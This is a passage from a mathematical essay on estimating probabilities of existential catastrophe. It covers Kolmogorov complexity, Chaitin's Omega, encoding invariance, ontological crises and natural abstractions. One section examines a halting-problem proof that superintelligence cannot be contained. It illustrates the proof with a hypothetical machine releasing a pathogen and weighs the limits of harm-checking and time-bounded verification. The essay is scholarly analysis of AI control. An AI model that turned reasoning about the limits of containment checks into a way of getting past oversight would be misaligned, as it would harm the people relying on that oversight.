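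These programs are tiny. The definition "fewer than 5,000 humans are alive at some time before 2100" has 58 characters, or 464 bits in a common text encoding, and a program that could find the humans in a simulated world would be far longer. For 464 bits, the guaranteed error is about $10^{-140}$. In the earlier example with seven futures, this definition had an error of 7 percent, mostly because it left out permanent disempowerment. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because that estimator used her own beliefs instead of the universal prior, but the theorem clearly does not explain the 7 percent error.

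The formula gives the minimum error, and the actual error can be far larger. For example, a program that always answers no is about as short as a program can be, but its error is the entire probability of a permanent loss. The theorem shows that a simple predicate has some error, but not that the error is large.

We can get a better idea of the actual error by counting more than one misclassified future. The classifier that reads 1,000 bits is wrong about 1,000 zeros followed by ones, but it is also wrong about 1,001 zeros followed by ones, and so on for every larger number $N$. Hutter's upper bound on the complexity of a number implies that each of these futures has a probability of at least $1/(N(\log_2 N)^2)$, multiplied by some constant that is the same for all of them. If the classifier reads $L$ bits, the sum is

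$$\sum_{N \ge L} \frac{1}{N(\log_2 N)^2} \approx \frac{0.48}{\ln L}$$

For $L = 1{,}000$ this is about 7 percent, compared with 0.001 percent for the single future with $N = 1{,}000$. Reading a million bits reduces the sum only to 3.5 percent, and reading $10^{100}$ bits still leaves 0.2 percent. The unknown constant could make these figures much smaller, but it does not affect how slowly they fall. To reduce the sum to $10^{-30}$, the classifier would have to read a number of bits that itself has more than $10^{29}$ digits.

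Under the universal prior, no classifier that anyone could run comes close to the theorem's minimum. This is partly because the prior gives noticeable probability to futures in which civilisation lies in ruins for more than $10^{100}$ years and then flourishes for ever.

A forecaster with a more ordinary model doesn't have this problem. In the invented five-state model, civilisation eventually ends up secure, extinct or locked into a loss, and the chance that the outcome is still undecided after 1,000 centuries is less than $10^{-34}$. A classifier could follow the model for that long, output yes if civilisation is extinct or locked in, and be wrong with at most that probability. Following it for $10^{100}$ centuries would take only a few more bits of code and make the error far smaller. Within this model there is no trade-off between length and error, because a short program can be as accurate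 as the forecaster likes.

### The halting problem and Chaitin's constant

The essay's second claim is that a classifier needs about $n$ incompressible bits to correctly sort every future of complexity up to $n$. The proof uses the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it stops or runs for ever. Suppose such a checker existed. Then we could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the result, stopping if the checker outputs "runs for ever" and running for ever if it outputs "stops". The checker's result for this program would be wrong either way.

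Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, compressed the answers to all such questions into a single number. If we feed a universal computer a program chosen by tossing coins, the probability that it eventually stops is

$$\Omega = \sum_{p\ \text{halts}} 2^{-|p|}$$

where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$. The programs have to be self-delimiting, which means that no halting program is the beginning of another, so the probabilities never add up to more than 1.

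We can use the first $n$ binary digits of $\Omega$ to solve the halting problem for every program of up to $n$ bits. Suppose the first three digits are 101, so that $\Omega$ is between 0.625 and 0.75. We run all programs in parallel and add up the probabilities of those that halt. Once a one-bit program and a three-bit program have halted, the total is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. If another program of three bits or fewer halted later, it would add at least 0.125 and bring the total to at least 0.75, but $\Omega$ is less than that. So the other programs of up to three bits never halt.

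*Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (Barmpalias, 2017) cites a calculation that, for one particular computer, the first 7,780 digits of Omega contain the answer to the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Extracting the answer would take unrealistically long.

Nobody can compress these digits by more than a constant amount. *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega* connects this to the halting problem. With the first $n$ digits, we can find every program of up to $n$ bits that halts, run them all, and print a string that none of them printed, so no program of $n$ bits or fewer prints it. If a program much shorter than $n$ bits could produce the digits, we could extend it slightly to print this string, which is a contradiction.

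Deciding whether a loss is permanent is harder than the ordinary halting problem, so the essay adds a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program stops. With this oracle, a program could look for the last good year by checking, for each year in turn, whether a search for a later good year would ever succeed. The program stops when the answer is no, so it stops exactly when the loss is permanent. But the oracle works only for ordinary programs, and by Turing's argument, no program that uses the oracle can decide in general which oracle-using programs will stop.

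Programs that use the oracle have their own halting probability, written $\Omega^{\emptyset'}$. Its digits are "2-random", so even someone with a halting oracle could not compress them by more than a constant. Numbers of this kind also arise from other second-level questions. Barmpalias reports that if we supply a universal machine with random data, the probability that it gives an output for every input is one minus such a number.

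### Being right about every simple future

The essay uses completeness to turn each program $p$ that consults the oracle into a future that is a permanent loss exactly when $p$ stops. One way to do this is to replace the oracle with guesses. An ordinary computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and guess that those still running will never stop. It keeps rerunning $p$ with its latest guesses, printing a 0 whenever $p$ stops in the same way as last time and a 1 otherwise. If $p$ stops with a true oracle, the relevant guesses eventually become correct, and the computer eventually prints only zeros. If $p$ doesn't stop, any apparent halt relies on a wrong guess that the computer eventually corrects, so it prints infinitely many ones.

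The program for such a future consists of $p$ and some fixed instructions, so its complexity is at most $|p|$ plus a constant. A classifier that is right about every future of complexity up to $n$ must therefore contain the correct answers about nearly all oracle programs of up to $n$ bits. Simulating more years wouldn't provide these answers, because a classifier can simulate only finitely many years. Observing the world wouldn't provide them either, because the observations so far fit both a future that recovers and one that doesn't.

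The essay then claims that knowing which programs of up to $n$ bits halt determines the halting probability to within $2^{-n}$, and so gives its first $n$ digits. This step is wrong because it greatly underestimates how much the longer programs contribute.

Barmpalias reports a result by the mathematician Robert Solovay, first published in Downey and Hirschfeldt's textbook on algorithmic randomness, that roughly $2^{n-K(n)}$ programs of length $n$ halt. Each has a probability of $2^{-n}$, so together they contribute about $2^{-K(n)}$. For $n = 1{,}000$, Hutter's bound shows that $K(n)$ is at most about 17 bits plus a constant. Leaving the constant aside, programs of exactly 1,000 bits contribute at least about one in 100,000, but by the essay's argument, all longer programs combined contribute at most $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$. The contributions of all lengths above 1,000 add up to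 about 7 percent, again leaving the constant aside, which is the same sum as for the runs of zeros.

*Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* reports a calculation that ran into this problem. The researchers found all the halting programs of up to 84 bits for a particular computer but obtained only 64 exact digits of $\Omega$. Even that required a special property of their method that limited how many longer programs could halt. Without such a limit, the list of halting programs might not have fixed a single digit.

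Tadaki (2009), in *Chaitin Ω numbers and halting problems*, settled how many digits the list does determine. Given $n$ and all the halting programs of up to $n$ bits, no general method can calculate the first $n$ digits. It is possible to calculate the first $n - f(n)$ digits, minus a constant, exactly when

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} 2^{-f(n)} < \infty$$

Here $f(n)$ is any loss that a program can compute from $n$. A loss of $\log_2 n$ digits is slightly too small, because the sum becomes $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which grows without limit. A loss of $2\log_2 n$ digits is enough, because $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ has a finite sum. For $n = 1{,}000$, these losses are about 10 and 20 digits.

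Tadaki recovers so many digits by constructing programs that stop if $\Omega$ is greater than a particular number and using the list to see which of them stop, rather than by adding up the probabilities of the halting programs. The loss occurs because each program also has to encode the value of $n$. His theorem concerns ordinary programs, but the proof appears to carry over if we give every program the same halting oracle.

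The essay's conclusion still holds, because it doesn't depend on the digits of the halting probability. Suppose we have the oracle and a classifier that correctly classifies every future of complexity up to $n$. We can use the classifier to find which oracle programs of up to nearly $n$ bits halt, run them, and print a string that none of them printed. If the classifier had a program much shorter than $n$ bits, we would again have a contradiction, a short program that prints a string no short program can print.

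This argument also requires us to know $n$, and writing it down could add about $\log_2 n$ bits. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, avoid the same loss in a related proof. If the classifier's program is $d$ bits shorter than $n$, we can write down $d$ instead and add it to the program's length to recover $n$. Describing $d$ takes only about $\log_2 d$ bits. If $d$ is large, that is much less than the $d$ bits saved, which leads to a contradiction unless $d$ is below some constant. The classifier therefore needs at least $n$ bits minus a constant, even if its programmer has a halting oracle.

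An easier proof is enough to show how long the classifier has to be. To establish the minimum error, we constructed a future that $C$ misclassifies and whose complexity is at most $K(C) + c$. If $C$ is right about every future of complexity up to $n$, this future must have complexity greater than $n$, so $K(C) + c > n$. This proof requires neither completeness nor Chaitin's constant. The longer proof also shows that having the answers to all ordinary halting questions would not make the classifier much shorter.

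The essay sums up the theorem as saying that halving the error requires one more incompressible bit. One bit is the minimum, and the actual number may be higher. By the estimate above, futures with a complexity of more than 1,000 bits have a total probability of several percent, before accounting for the constant. A classifier could be right about every simpler future and still have an error of that size.

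The constants can also be large. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin wrote a complete program to prove that the first $n$ digits of $\Omega$ have a complexity of more than $n - c$, and found that $c$ was 1,883 bits. In a tutorial version, which uses a different programming language, $c$ is 9,488. With $c$ at 1,883, the theorem gives no useful bound for the first 1,883 digits.

The essay gives no value for its own constant, which might be small in a suitable language. But if it were also 1,883, the guaranteed error of a 20-bit classifier would be $10^{-573}$ instead of one in a million. With a constant that large, the theorem wouldn't rule out a very short classifier that was right about every future of complexity up to 1,800 bits.

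### Whether a program will harm anyone

Computer scientists have used the halting problem to argue for other limits on what we can know about AI. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) prove that no program can correctly decide in every case whether running another program would harm humans.

The proof takes any program and adds an instruction to harm people once the program halts. For example, a machine might look for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and release a pathogen if it finds one. The machine is dangerous only if Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists, is false. Since the search could be replaced by any computation, a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem.

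Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds. They assume it could run any program and its input could be as complicated as the state of the world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which also holds that powerful AI is uncontainable, notes that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs". Engineers can verify some restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling. But Alfonseca and colleagues argue that these restrictions would prevent a superintelligence from helping with problems like epidemics and climate change.

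The result also depends on its definition of containment. A control strategy has to stop the machine if it would do harm and let it run otherwise. A strategy that blocks every program it cannot prove safe would fail this standard, because it would sometimes block a harmless one. But someone mainly worried about catastrophe might accept many false alarms, and the theorem does not rule out a checker whose only errors are false alarms.

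We can also make the question decidable simply by limiting the running time. Suppose we ask only whether the machine will release the pathogen before 2100, and its hardware can carry out at most $10^{30}$ steps by then. We can simulate $10^{30}$ steps and see whether the search succeeds. If it would succeed only after a trillion years, the answer is still no. Tadaki uses the same fact in his proofs. Once he has an upper limit on how long the halting programs take, he can identify them by running every program for that long.

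A limit makes the question decidable but not necessarily easy. No general method can predict $N$ steps of an arbitrary program in far fewer than $N$ steps, so the check may take about as long as the program itself. The simulation would also have to include the people the machine might harm. These are serious obstacles to checking a real AI system, but the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues does not address them.

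Even without a time limit, an undecidable problem can be easy in most cases. *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) cites a result by Calude and Stay that most programs either stop quickly or never stop. Bienvenu and colleagues warn that claims about "most programs" depend heavily on the programming language. For one kind of Turing machine, whose memory tape has an end, a simple method can predict halting with a success rate that approaches 100 percent as the machines get larger, because most of them soon run off the end of the tape. Neither result would help much with an AI system deliberately designed to wait a long time before doing harm.

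A time limit also removes the essay's trade-off. An event with a time limit, such as a loss that begins before 2100 and lasts at least 1,000 years, is not a tail event. The theorem therefore does not apply to it, and a classifier can sort every future correctly.

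## Checking how far the estimate depends on concepts and encoding

The choice of ontology or encoding can change the estimate even when a classifier sorts every future correctly. The ontology determines which futures the predicate applies to, and the encoding determines how much prior weight those futures get.

Suppose an estimator gives 4 percent to futures in which nobody of any kind is alive at the end of 2100, and 10 percent to futures in which everyone has uploaded their mind to a computer by then. If she counts uploaded people as human, "no living human on 31 December 2100" has a probability of 4 percent. If she doesn't, the probability is 14 percent, although no future has become more or less likely. Now suppose she counts uploaded people as human but switches to a language in which every hypothesis about total extinction is one bit shorter. The definition covers the same futures as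 before, but their weight doubles relative to the rest, so the probability rises from 4 percent to 7.7 percent.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* uses the word "framework" for both the choice of concepts and the choice of encoding, and compares a framework to a programming language. The comparison suits the choice of encoding much better.

### How far an encoding can move the odds

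The invariance theorem, which Hutter describes as often regarded as the birth of algorithmic information theory, limits what a change of encoding can do. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$, there are constants $c_{UV}$ and $c_{VU}$ such that for every object $x$

$$K_V(x) \le K_U(x) + c_{UV} \quad\text{and}\quad K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c_{VU}$$

The constants are the lengths of the translators in the two directions, and $c$ is their sum. The LessWrong essay proves that the log-odds between any two hypotheses can differ by at most $c$ bits between the encodings, whatever the evidence, because the evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor in both.

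The bound for a pair of hypotheses also holds for an event, which is the case an estimator needs. Switching from $U$ to $V$ multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by a factor between $2^{-c_{UV}}$ and $2^{c_{VU}}$. The total weights for "yes" and "no" each change by a factor in that range, so the odds of the event change by a factor of at most $2^c$.

If translation takes 10 bits in total, the factor is 1,024. A probability of 10 percent corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by 1,024 gives 1,024 to 9, or about 99 percent, and dividing them by 1,024 gives 1 to 9,216, or about 0.01 percent. Even a total of 3 bits allows any probability from 1.4 to 47 percent.

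These are the most extreme cases. The estimate would rise from 10 to 99 percent only if every hypothesis that leads to catastrophe gained as much weight as the translators allow and every other hypothesis lost as much as they allow. If the new language makes every description five bits longer, the estimate does not change.

However, ten bits is very short for a translator. Like the constants in Chaitin's programs, translators between real languages could easily run to thousands of bits. With a total of 1,000 bits, the theorem allows a 10 percent estimate to become anything from about $10^{-302}$ to within about $10^{-300}$ of certainty. The essay mentions the bound to reassure readers that P(doom) cannot be just anything, but the bound is too loose to help much.

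The author argues that averaging over many hypotheses may not make the estimate more stable than the odds between two of them, because a change of language could favour or penalise a whole group of hypotheses at once. Suppose one group gives an average probability of doom of 80 percent and the other gives 5 percent. If one language favours the high-risk group by 5 bits, a factor of 32, the overall probability of doom is 78 percent. If another language favours the low-risk group by 5 bits, the overall probability is 7 percent. The author calls this reversal "complexity inversion".

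The argument works only if the two languages favour opposite groups. If both favour the high-risk group, one by 5 bits and the other by 3, the estimates are similar, at 78 and 72 percent. It is not known whether Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's ways of thinking would favour opposite groups, because nobody has written either way of thinking as a programming language and measured the lengths.

### A language built around one catastrophe

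The theorem limits the difference between any two given languages, but no single limit covers all languages. For any catastrophe that a program can print, we can build a language in which its probability is close to 1.

Take a universal machine and choose one computable future that matches history so far and ends in catastrophe. Now build a new machine that reads its program one bit at a time. If it finds a 0 among the first $n$ bits, it prints the chosen future. If the first $n$ bits are all 1s, it runs the rest of the program on the old machine. The new machine is still universal, because it can run any old program preceded by $n$ 1s. But if we feed it coin tosses, at least one of the first $n$ bits will almost certainly be 0, so

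$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \ge 1 - 2^{-n}$$

For $n = 10$ this is 99.9 percent. The evidence so far cannot lower this figure, because the chosen future agrees with all of that evidence. If we reserve the short programs for a safe future instead, the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.1 percent.

One could reply that we should use a natural language for describing the world, with short names for common operations such as counting and repeating but no special command for catastrophe. This seems right in practice, since the essay's question is only whether a probability is stable across *reasonable* frameworks, and results from a rigged machine don't bear on that. But it is hard to turn "natural" into a rule. We could prefer machines that have short descriptions, but then we would need a language in which to measure the descriptions.

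Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates the problem with a string of zeros. On what he calls a "natural" machine, "zeros for ever" has a shorter program than "ten zeros, then ones for ever", while the reverse is true on a "gruesome" machine. The word "gruesome" refers to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's made-up colour "grue", which applies to green things already observed and blue things not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far has been both green and grue, so we cannot tell from the observations which colour to expect next. Likewise, a record of good years up to 2026 fits both "good years for ever" and "good years until 2040, then ruin". The second pattern will get more weight in a language that has a basic term for it, and a forecaster who objects will need a reason beyond the record.

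If the object being predicted comes from a real learning process, that process can give us a reason to choose one machine over another. For example, if we want to predict which goals a neural network will acquire in training, the relevant machine is one that gives short programs to the functions such networks learn easily. Finding it would require a detailed understanding of how networks learn, but the choice of machine could at least be right or wrong. This reasoning does not help with the entire future of humanity, because no training process that we can study produces whole histories.

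A subjective Bayesian can decline to look for the correct language. The 10 percent is her degree of belief, and the fact that some language gives 99.9 percent matters no more to her than the fact that some person is sure of doom. This defends her own estimate, but she needs another argument to persuade anyone who starts from a different one.

### Convergence, computability and Neth's dilemma

Proponents of the universal prior often reply that the choice of language stops mattering once there is enough evidence, which Neth calls the *convergence reply*. Two universal priors based on different machines assign probability zero to the same events, because each gives every computable future at least a fixed fraction of the weight that the other gives it. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event almost surely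 shrinks to zero as both are updated on more of the same sequence. The result covers tail events such as permanent loss.

But the theorem doesn't guarantee its result by any particular date, and an estimator wants a probability before the catastrophe. If two hypotheses make identical predictions until 2040, nothing observed before 2040 can change the odds between them.

Another well-known problem with the universal prior is that no program can compute it. The usual reply is to use a computable approximation, for example by searching for short programs for a limited time. Neth's dilemma is that this reply does not work together with the earlier one, because computable approximations need not converge.

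The reason is a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable prior, we can build a sequence by doing the opposite of what the prior predicts. The next bit is 1 if the prior gives 1 less than a 50 percent chance, and 0 otherwise. A program can generate this sequence by running the prior and reversing its predictions. But the prior never gives the correct next bit more than a 50 percent chance, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. A different prior may give the same sequence a positive probability, and then the guarantee of convergence no longer applies. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that priors related in this way can move towards maximal disagreement as they receive the same evidence.

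For example, one forecaster treats every year as a fair coin toss between good and bad. Another gives half her probability to the coin and half to "every year is good". After ten good years, the second forecaster gives "every year is good" a probability of 99.9 percent, since the coin had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing that record. The first forecaster still gives it zero, because a coin will eventually come up bad. Each further good year raises the second forecaster's probability, while the first forecaster's stays at zero.

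The essay mentions Nielsen and Stewart's theorem in a footnote, to describe what could happen if rival frameworks gave each other's catastrophes zero probability. As a partial remedy, forecasters can avoid this kind of deadlock by giving some weight to each other's main hypotheses. If the first forecaster had given "every year is good" just 0.1 percent at the start, he would have reached 99.9 percent after twenty good years.

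Neth considers requiring all acceptable approximations to agree on what has probability zero. He objects that they would then have to rule out some computable sequences in advance, whereas the universal prior is supposed to be able to learn every computable pattern. This objection matters less to someone estimating the chance of a catastrophe this century than to someone looking for a universal foundation for science, because the estimator has already ruled out some computable patterns, such as civilisation rising and falling in step with the twin primes.

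Neth sets aside another problem in a footnote. To apply a universal prior to the stock market, someone must first represent the stock market as a string of bits, and there are many ways to do this. The same is true of a future. The choice of representation depends on the estimator's concepts and determines what each string stands for, whereas the choice of machine affects each string's weight.

### When the concepts change

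A predicate can work well with one set of concepts and stop working when they change. Today, we can apply the earlier rule, "fewer than 5,000 humans are alive at some time before 2100", without specifying whether to count bodies, minds or people. Each human has one body and one mind, and nobody can copy either, so the three totals are the same.

Suppose that by 2095 no biological humans are left, and computers are running ten million copies of 3,000 people who uploaded themselves. The rule is satisfied if we count human bodies (none) or original people (3,000), but not if we count running minds (ten million). If the computers pause for an hour, we also have to decide whether anyone was alive during that hour. A clairvoyant who knew every physical fact about 2095 still couldn't answer the question, because "human" and "alive" no longer have a settled meaning in this scenario.

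de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, examines this problem for artificial agents with goals. An agent that knows classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer has a definite meaning. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, and says that the agent has to resolve it before it can make plans.

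One way to avoid a crisis is to define the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since its possible perceptions stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because we care about the world, not the agent's perceptions. An estimator could similarly ask whether "anyone answers a radio call on 31 December 2100". The question would still apply if the concept of a human being changed, but an automatic reply from an empty building would count as survival.

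De Blanc proposes translating from the new ontology back to the old one. The translation, $\phi$, takes each state in the new model and gives the probability that it corresponds to each state in the old model. A second translation goes the other way. A program searches for the pair of translations that best allows each model to reproduce the other's predictions about the effects of actions and what the agent will see. If $U$ is the original goal, the agent then uses $U \circ \phi$, which translates a new state into the old terms and applies the original goal.

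He tests this with an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end, or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second position with the old second, the fourth with the old third, and the middle one with either the old second or the old third, with a probability of about one half each. The agent's goal therefore stayed at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

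A predicate can replace the goal in this method, but the answer might not be a clear yes or no. If the original predicate were "the agent is in the third position", then after the translation the new fourth position would satisfy it, and the new middle position would satisfy it with a probability of about one half. Similarly, an upload might count as half a human, and the estimator would have to decide how to treat that half.

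The result also depends on what the models describe. If they include only conversation, an upload behaves like a human being and the translation will match the two, but it won't if they include blood tests. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies, and he leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors change.

Philosophers also ask how new concepts should change the probabilities themselves. They call gaining such concepts *awareness growth*, and it differs from ordinary learning because the person had not considered the new possibility before. It can be a *refinement*, which divides a familiar possibility into finer ones, or an *expansion*, which adds one that was missing. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed "reverse Bayesianism", a rule that keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities the same.

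For example, a forecaster who has never heard of uploading gives 4 percent to extinction and 96 percent to biological survival. She then learns about uploading and gives 10 percent to a world of uploads. If she follows the rule, her first two probabilities shrink in proportion, to 3.6 and 86.4 percent.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that this rule is not a general requirement of rationality, because a new possibility can be relevant to the old ones. For example, the forecaster might realise that a world able to scan brains could also build much more dangerous machines, and raise her probability of extinction to 6 percent. Adding a concept can therefore change which futures count as existential catastrophes and how likely they are, so a forecaster who revises her predicate should check her probabilities too.

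### Concepts that different reasoners may share

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, argues that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" will learn approximately the same high-level concepts. This is his *natural abstraction hypothesis*, quoted on the LessWrong topic page *Natural Abstraction*. If he is right, an estimator whose predicate uses such a concept is not relying on a personal choice, as they largely would be if every mind divided the world up differently.

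*The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (CallumMcDougall, 2021) suggests that we can safely treat "human" as a natural abstraction. It is less certain that human values are one. The post reports that Wentworth gave a probability of about 70 percent that a broad class of systems trained to make predictions would develop a simple representation of human values. This uncertainty is relevant to any predicate containing words such as "flourishing" or "potential".

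Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when one person's concept is certain to be translatable into another's. Two reasoners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each reasoner's variables have to account for everything the two sets have in common. Alice can guarantee that Bob's variable determines hers exactly when hers is a *natural latent*, which means that it meets two conditions:

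- *Mediation*: once we know the variable, one set of observations gives no further information about the other.
- *Redundancy*: either set of observations is enough to determine the variable.

Temperature is an example when a gas has settled to a uniform temperature and we compare two distant portions of it. We can work out the temperature from either portion, and once we know it, the molecules in one give us no further information about those in the other. The redundancy condition is necessary because Bob could choose an unhelpful variable, such as the complete state of either portion, and Alice's concept has to be recoverable from whichever he chooses. Wentworth and Lorell also show that the result holds approximately when the two conditions hold approximately.

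For an estimator, the theorem has two limitations. First, it requires Alice and Bob to already agree in their predictions about the observations in question, whereas people who argue about catastrophe often disagree about what will happen. They could still share concepts based on present-day observations, where their predictions match. Second, "living human body" and "human mind" almost always occur together in those observations. Two concepts that always coincide in the data are equally natural there, so the theorem does not determine which one we should apply to an uploaded person.

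Permanent loss seems even less likely to qualify, since separate observations of a finite stretch of history cannot each reveal it.

Experiments also provide evidence about shared concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they already have most of the concept. Wentworth and Lorell also cite a 2024 study in which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks converge on a common representation of reality as they become more capable. For each of 1,024 captioned images, Huh and colleagues compared the image's ten nearest neighbours in an image model with the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. The neighbours overlapped more when the language model was more capable.

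Four papers from 2026 have re-examined this evidence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Some similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions even for unrelated data, and networks with more layers offer more chances to find a good match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the images and captions so that they no longer matched, and measured how far the real scores exceeded the shuffled ones. Most of the evidence for convergence in overall structure disappeared. Items still had similar close neighbours across models, though not similar distances to them.

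*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the neighbour test with far more images. For one pair of models, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5 percent with 1,024 items to 0.8 percent with 15 million. In a large collection, an image model can match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photograph's caption with one about the same make of car. The models agreed on broad categories but organised the details differently. The trend towards greater agreement also levelled off in recent language models.

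Neither result settles the matter. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates the pattern of relations between items from the exact distances, and reports that the pattern converges even on a global scale. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that most of this global agreement repeats the agreement about nearest neighbours. They also argue that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues could have removed a real trend. Overlap falls in a larger collection, they add, partly because ten neighbours then cover a much smaller region. They think the studies disagree largely because their tests differ in strength, and they consider global convergence an open question.

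Agreement on broad categories gives an estimator some reason to expect other reasoners to recognise "person" or "city", but much less reason to expect them to draw the same boundaries in unusual cases, which predicates for catastrophe often depend on. All these models also learned from images and text that people produced, which may partly explain why they agree. A commenter on Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objects that languages, cultures and academic fields form different abstractions even though human brains are nearly identical.

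### Whether the missing bits come from the ontology

In the LessWrong essay, the author links concepts to precision by claiming that a precise classifier's incompressible bits must come from the estimator's own ontology. The author rules out computation and data as sources, and adds that different people need not choose the same bits.

The conclusion does not follow, because once the estimator has fixed the intended event, the bits are answers to mathematical questions. In the example of the collapsed society that searches for twin primes, two estimators who agree on what a good century is cannot differ as a matter of taste about whether its loss is permanent. They may both be unable to find out, but one who guesses wrongly has made a mistake rather than expressed a worldview.

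The essay's argument overlooks the difference between defining an event and deciding whether a future belongs to it. "From some point on, there is never another good year" is a short definition. Ontology matters when the estimator decides what makes a year good, and she can write that down in a finite description that others can read. The incompressible bits are needed to apply the definition correctly to every simple future, not to state it.

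If two people share an intended event and a prior, greater precision actually brings their estimates together. Let $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ be the errors of their classifiers $C_1$ and $C_2$ under that prior. Then

$$|P(C_1) - P(C_2)| \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

because the classifiers can disagree only about futures that at least one of them sorts wrongly. With errors of 1 and 2 percent, the estimates differ by at most 3 percentage points. If the two people use different encodings, they may still disagree about the probability of the intended event, but they would do so even with perfect classifiers.

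To rescue the inference, the author would need to show that the encoding affects which mistakes a good classifier makes. Conjecture 1 in the essay is close to this. Suppose two estimators want to capture the same event, each can use a classifier of at most $n$ bits, and their languages are hard to translate into each other. Neither can classify every future correctly, so each will try to be right about the futures that have the most weight in her own prior. The conjecture is that the best classifiers in the two languages will then disagree about at least one future. The author could not prove or disprove it, and the difficulty was showing that no single $n$-bit classifier could work equally well in both languages.

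The conjecture is too strong if it covers any two languages that need a long translator between them. For example, suppose one language has some unused short codes, and a second language is the same except that it assigns one of those codes to a random string of a million bits that describes neither a future nor a classifier. Translating from the second language into the first then takes about a million bits, because the translator has to contain the string. But the descriptions of every future and every classifier are the same length in both languages, so a classifier that is best in one is also best in the other.

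A repaired version would have to require the two languages to give substantially different weights to futures. That version may well be true, and this counterexample does not refute it. But it would still show only that the best classifiers differ somewhere, and the futures on which they differ might have a total probability of $10^{-30}$. The invariance theorem also limits how much the error can grow between encodings. If translation adds 10 bits in total, a classifier with an error of one in a million in one encoding has an error of at most about one in a thousand in the other.

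Adding detail to a definition can make it depend more on the reader's own concepts, as with the earlier exception for people who "willingly" become digital. It can also reduce that dependence. If an estimator adds "uploaded people count as human, and each running copy counts once", her rule becomes longer but leaves less to the reader's concept of a human being.

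## Measuring how much of a disagreement is about the definition

Two people who publish different probabilities of catastrophe may disagree about the future, or they may be estimating different events. If each estimates the probability of both events, we can work out how much of the gap comes from each difference.

Call the people A and B, and the events they have in mind $E_A$ and $E_B$. The appendix to *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* splits the gap into two parts, "predicate divergence" and "model divergence":

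$$P_A(E_A) - P_B(E_B) = \underbrace{P_A(E_A) - P_A(E_B)}_{\text{predicate divergence}} + \underbrace{P_A(E_B) - P_B(E_B)}_{\text{model divergence}}$$

The first part compares the two events using only A's beliefs. The second compares A's and B's beliefs about the same event. The identity holds for any numbers, because the right-hand side subtracts $P_A(E_B)$ and adds it back.

Here is an invented example, in which the broad event includes the narrow one.

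| | Broad event | Narrow event |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 6% |
| B | 5% | 2% |

A publishes 20 percent for the broad event and B publishes 2 percent for the narrow one, so the gap is 18 points. A's probability for the narrow event is 6 percent, which is 14 points below A's published figure and 4 points above B's. By this calculation, 14 of the 18 points come from the definition and 4 from beliefs.

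We could equally compare A and B on the broad event first. Then they differ by 15 points because of their beliefs, and the definition accounts for only 3 points, the amount B's probability falls when we switch to the narrow event.

The two calculations differ because A gives the futures that belong only to the broad event 14 percent and B gives them 3 percent. This 11-point difference is a disagreement about the world, but it affects the published gap only because A's definition includes those futures. It counts as part of the definition's share in the first calculation and as part of the beliefs' share in the second. Averaging the two would put 8.5 points on the definition and 9.5 on beliefs and hide the reason for the difference, so anyone comparing the estimates should report both splits.

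The result also depends on the scale. A's 20 percent is ten times B's 2 percent. The first calculation splits this ratio into a factor of 3.3 for the definition and 3 for beliefs, and the second splits it into 2.5 and 4. Measured as ratios, the two calculations are much closer together, and both causes matter in each.

Two people can publish the same estimate and still disagree. Suppose A gives 8 percent to the broad event and 2 percent to the narrow one, while B gives 12 percent and 8 percent. If A publishes the broad figure and B the narrow one, both report 8 percent, although B considers both events more likely than A does.

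### Headlines with missing numbers

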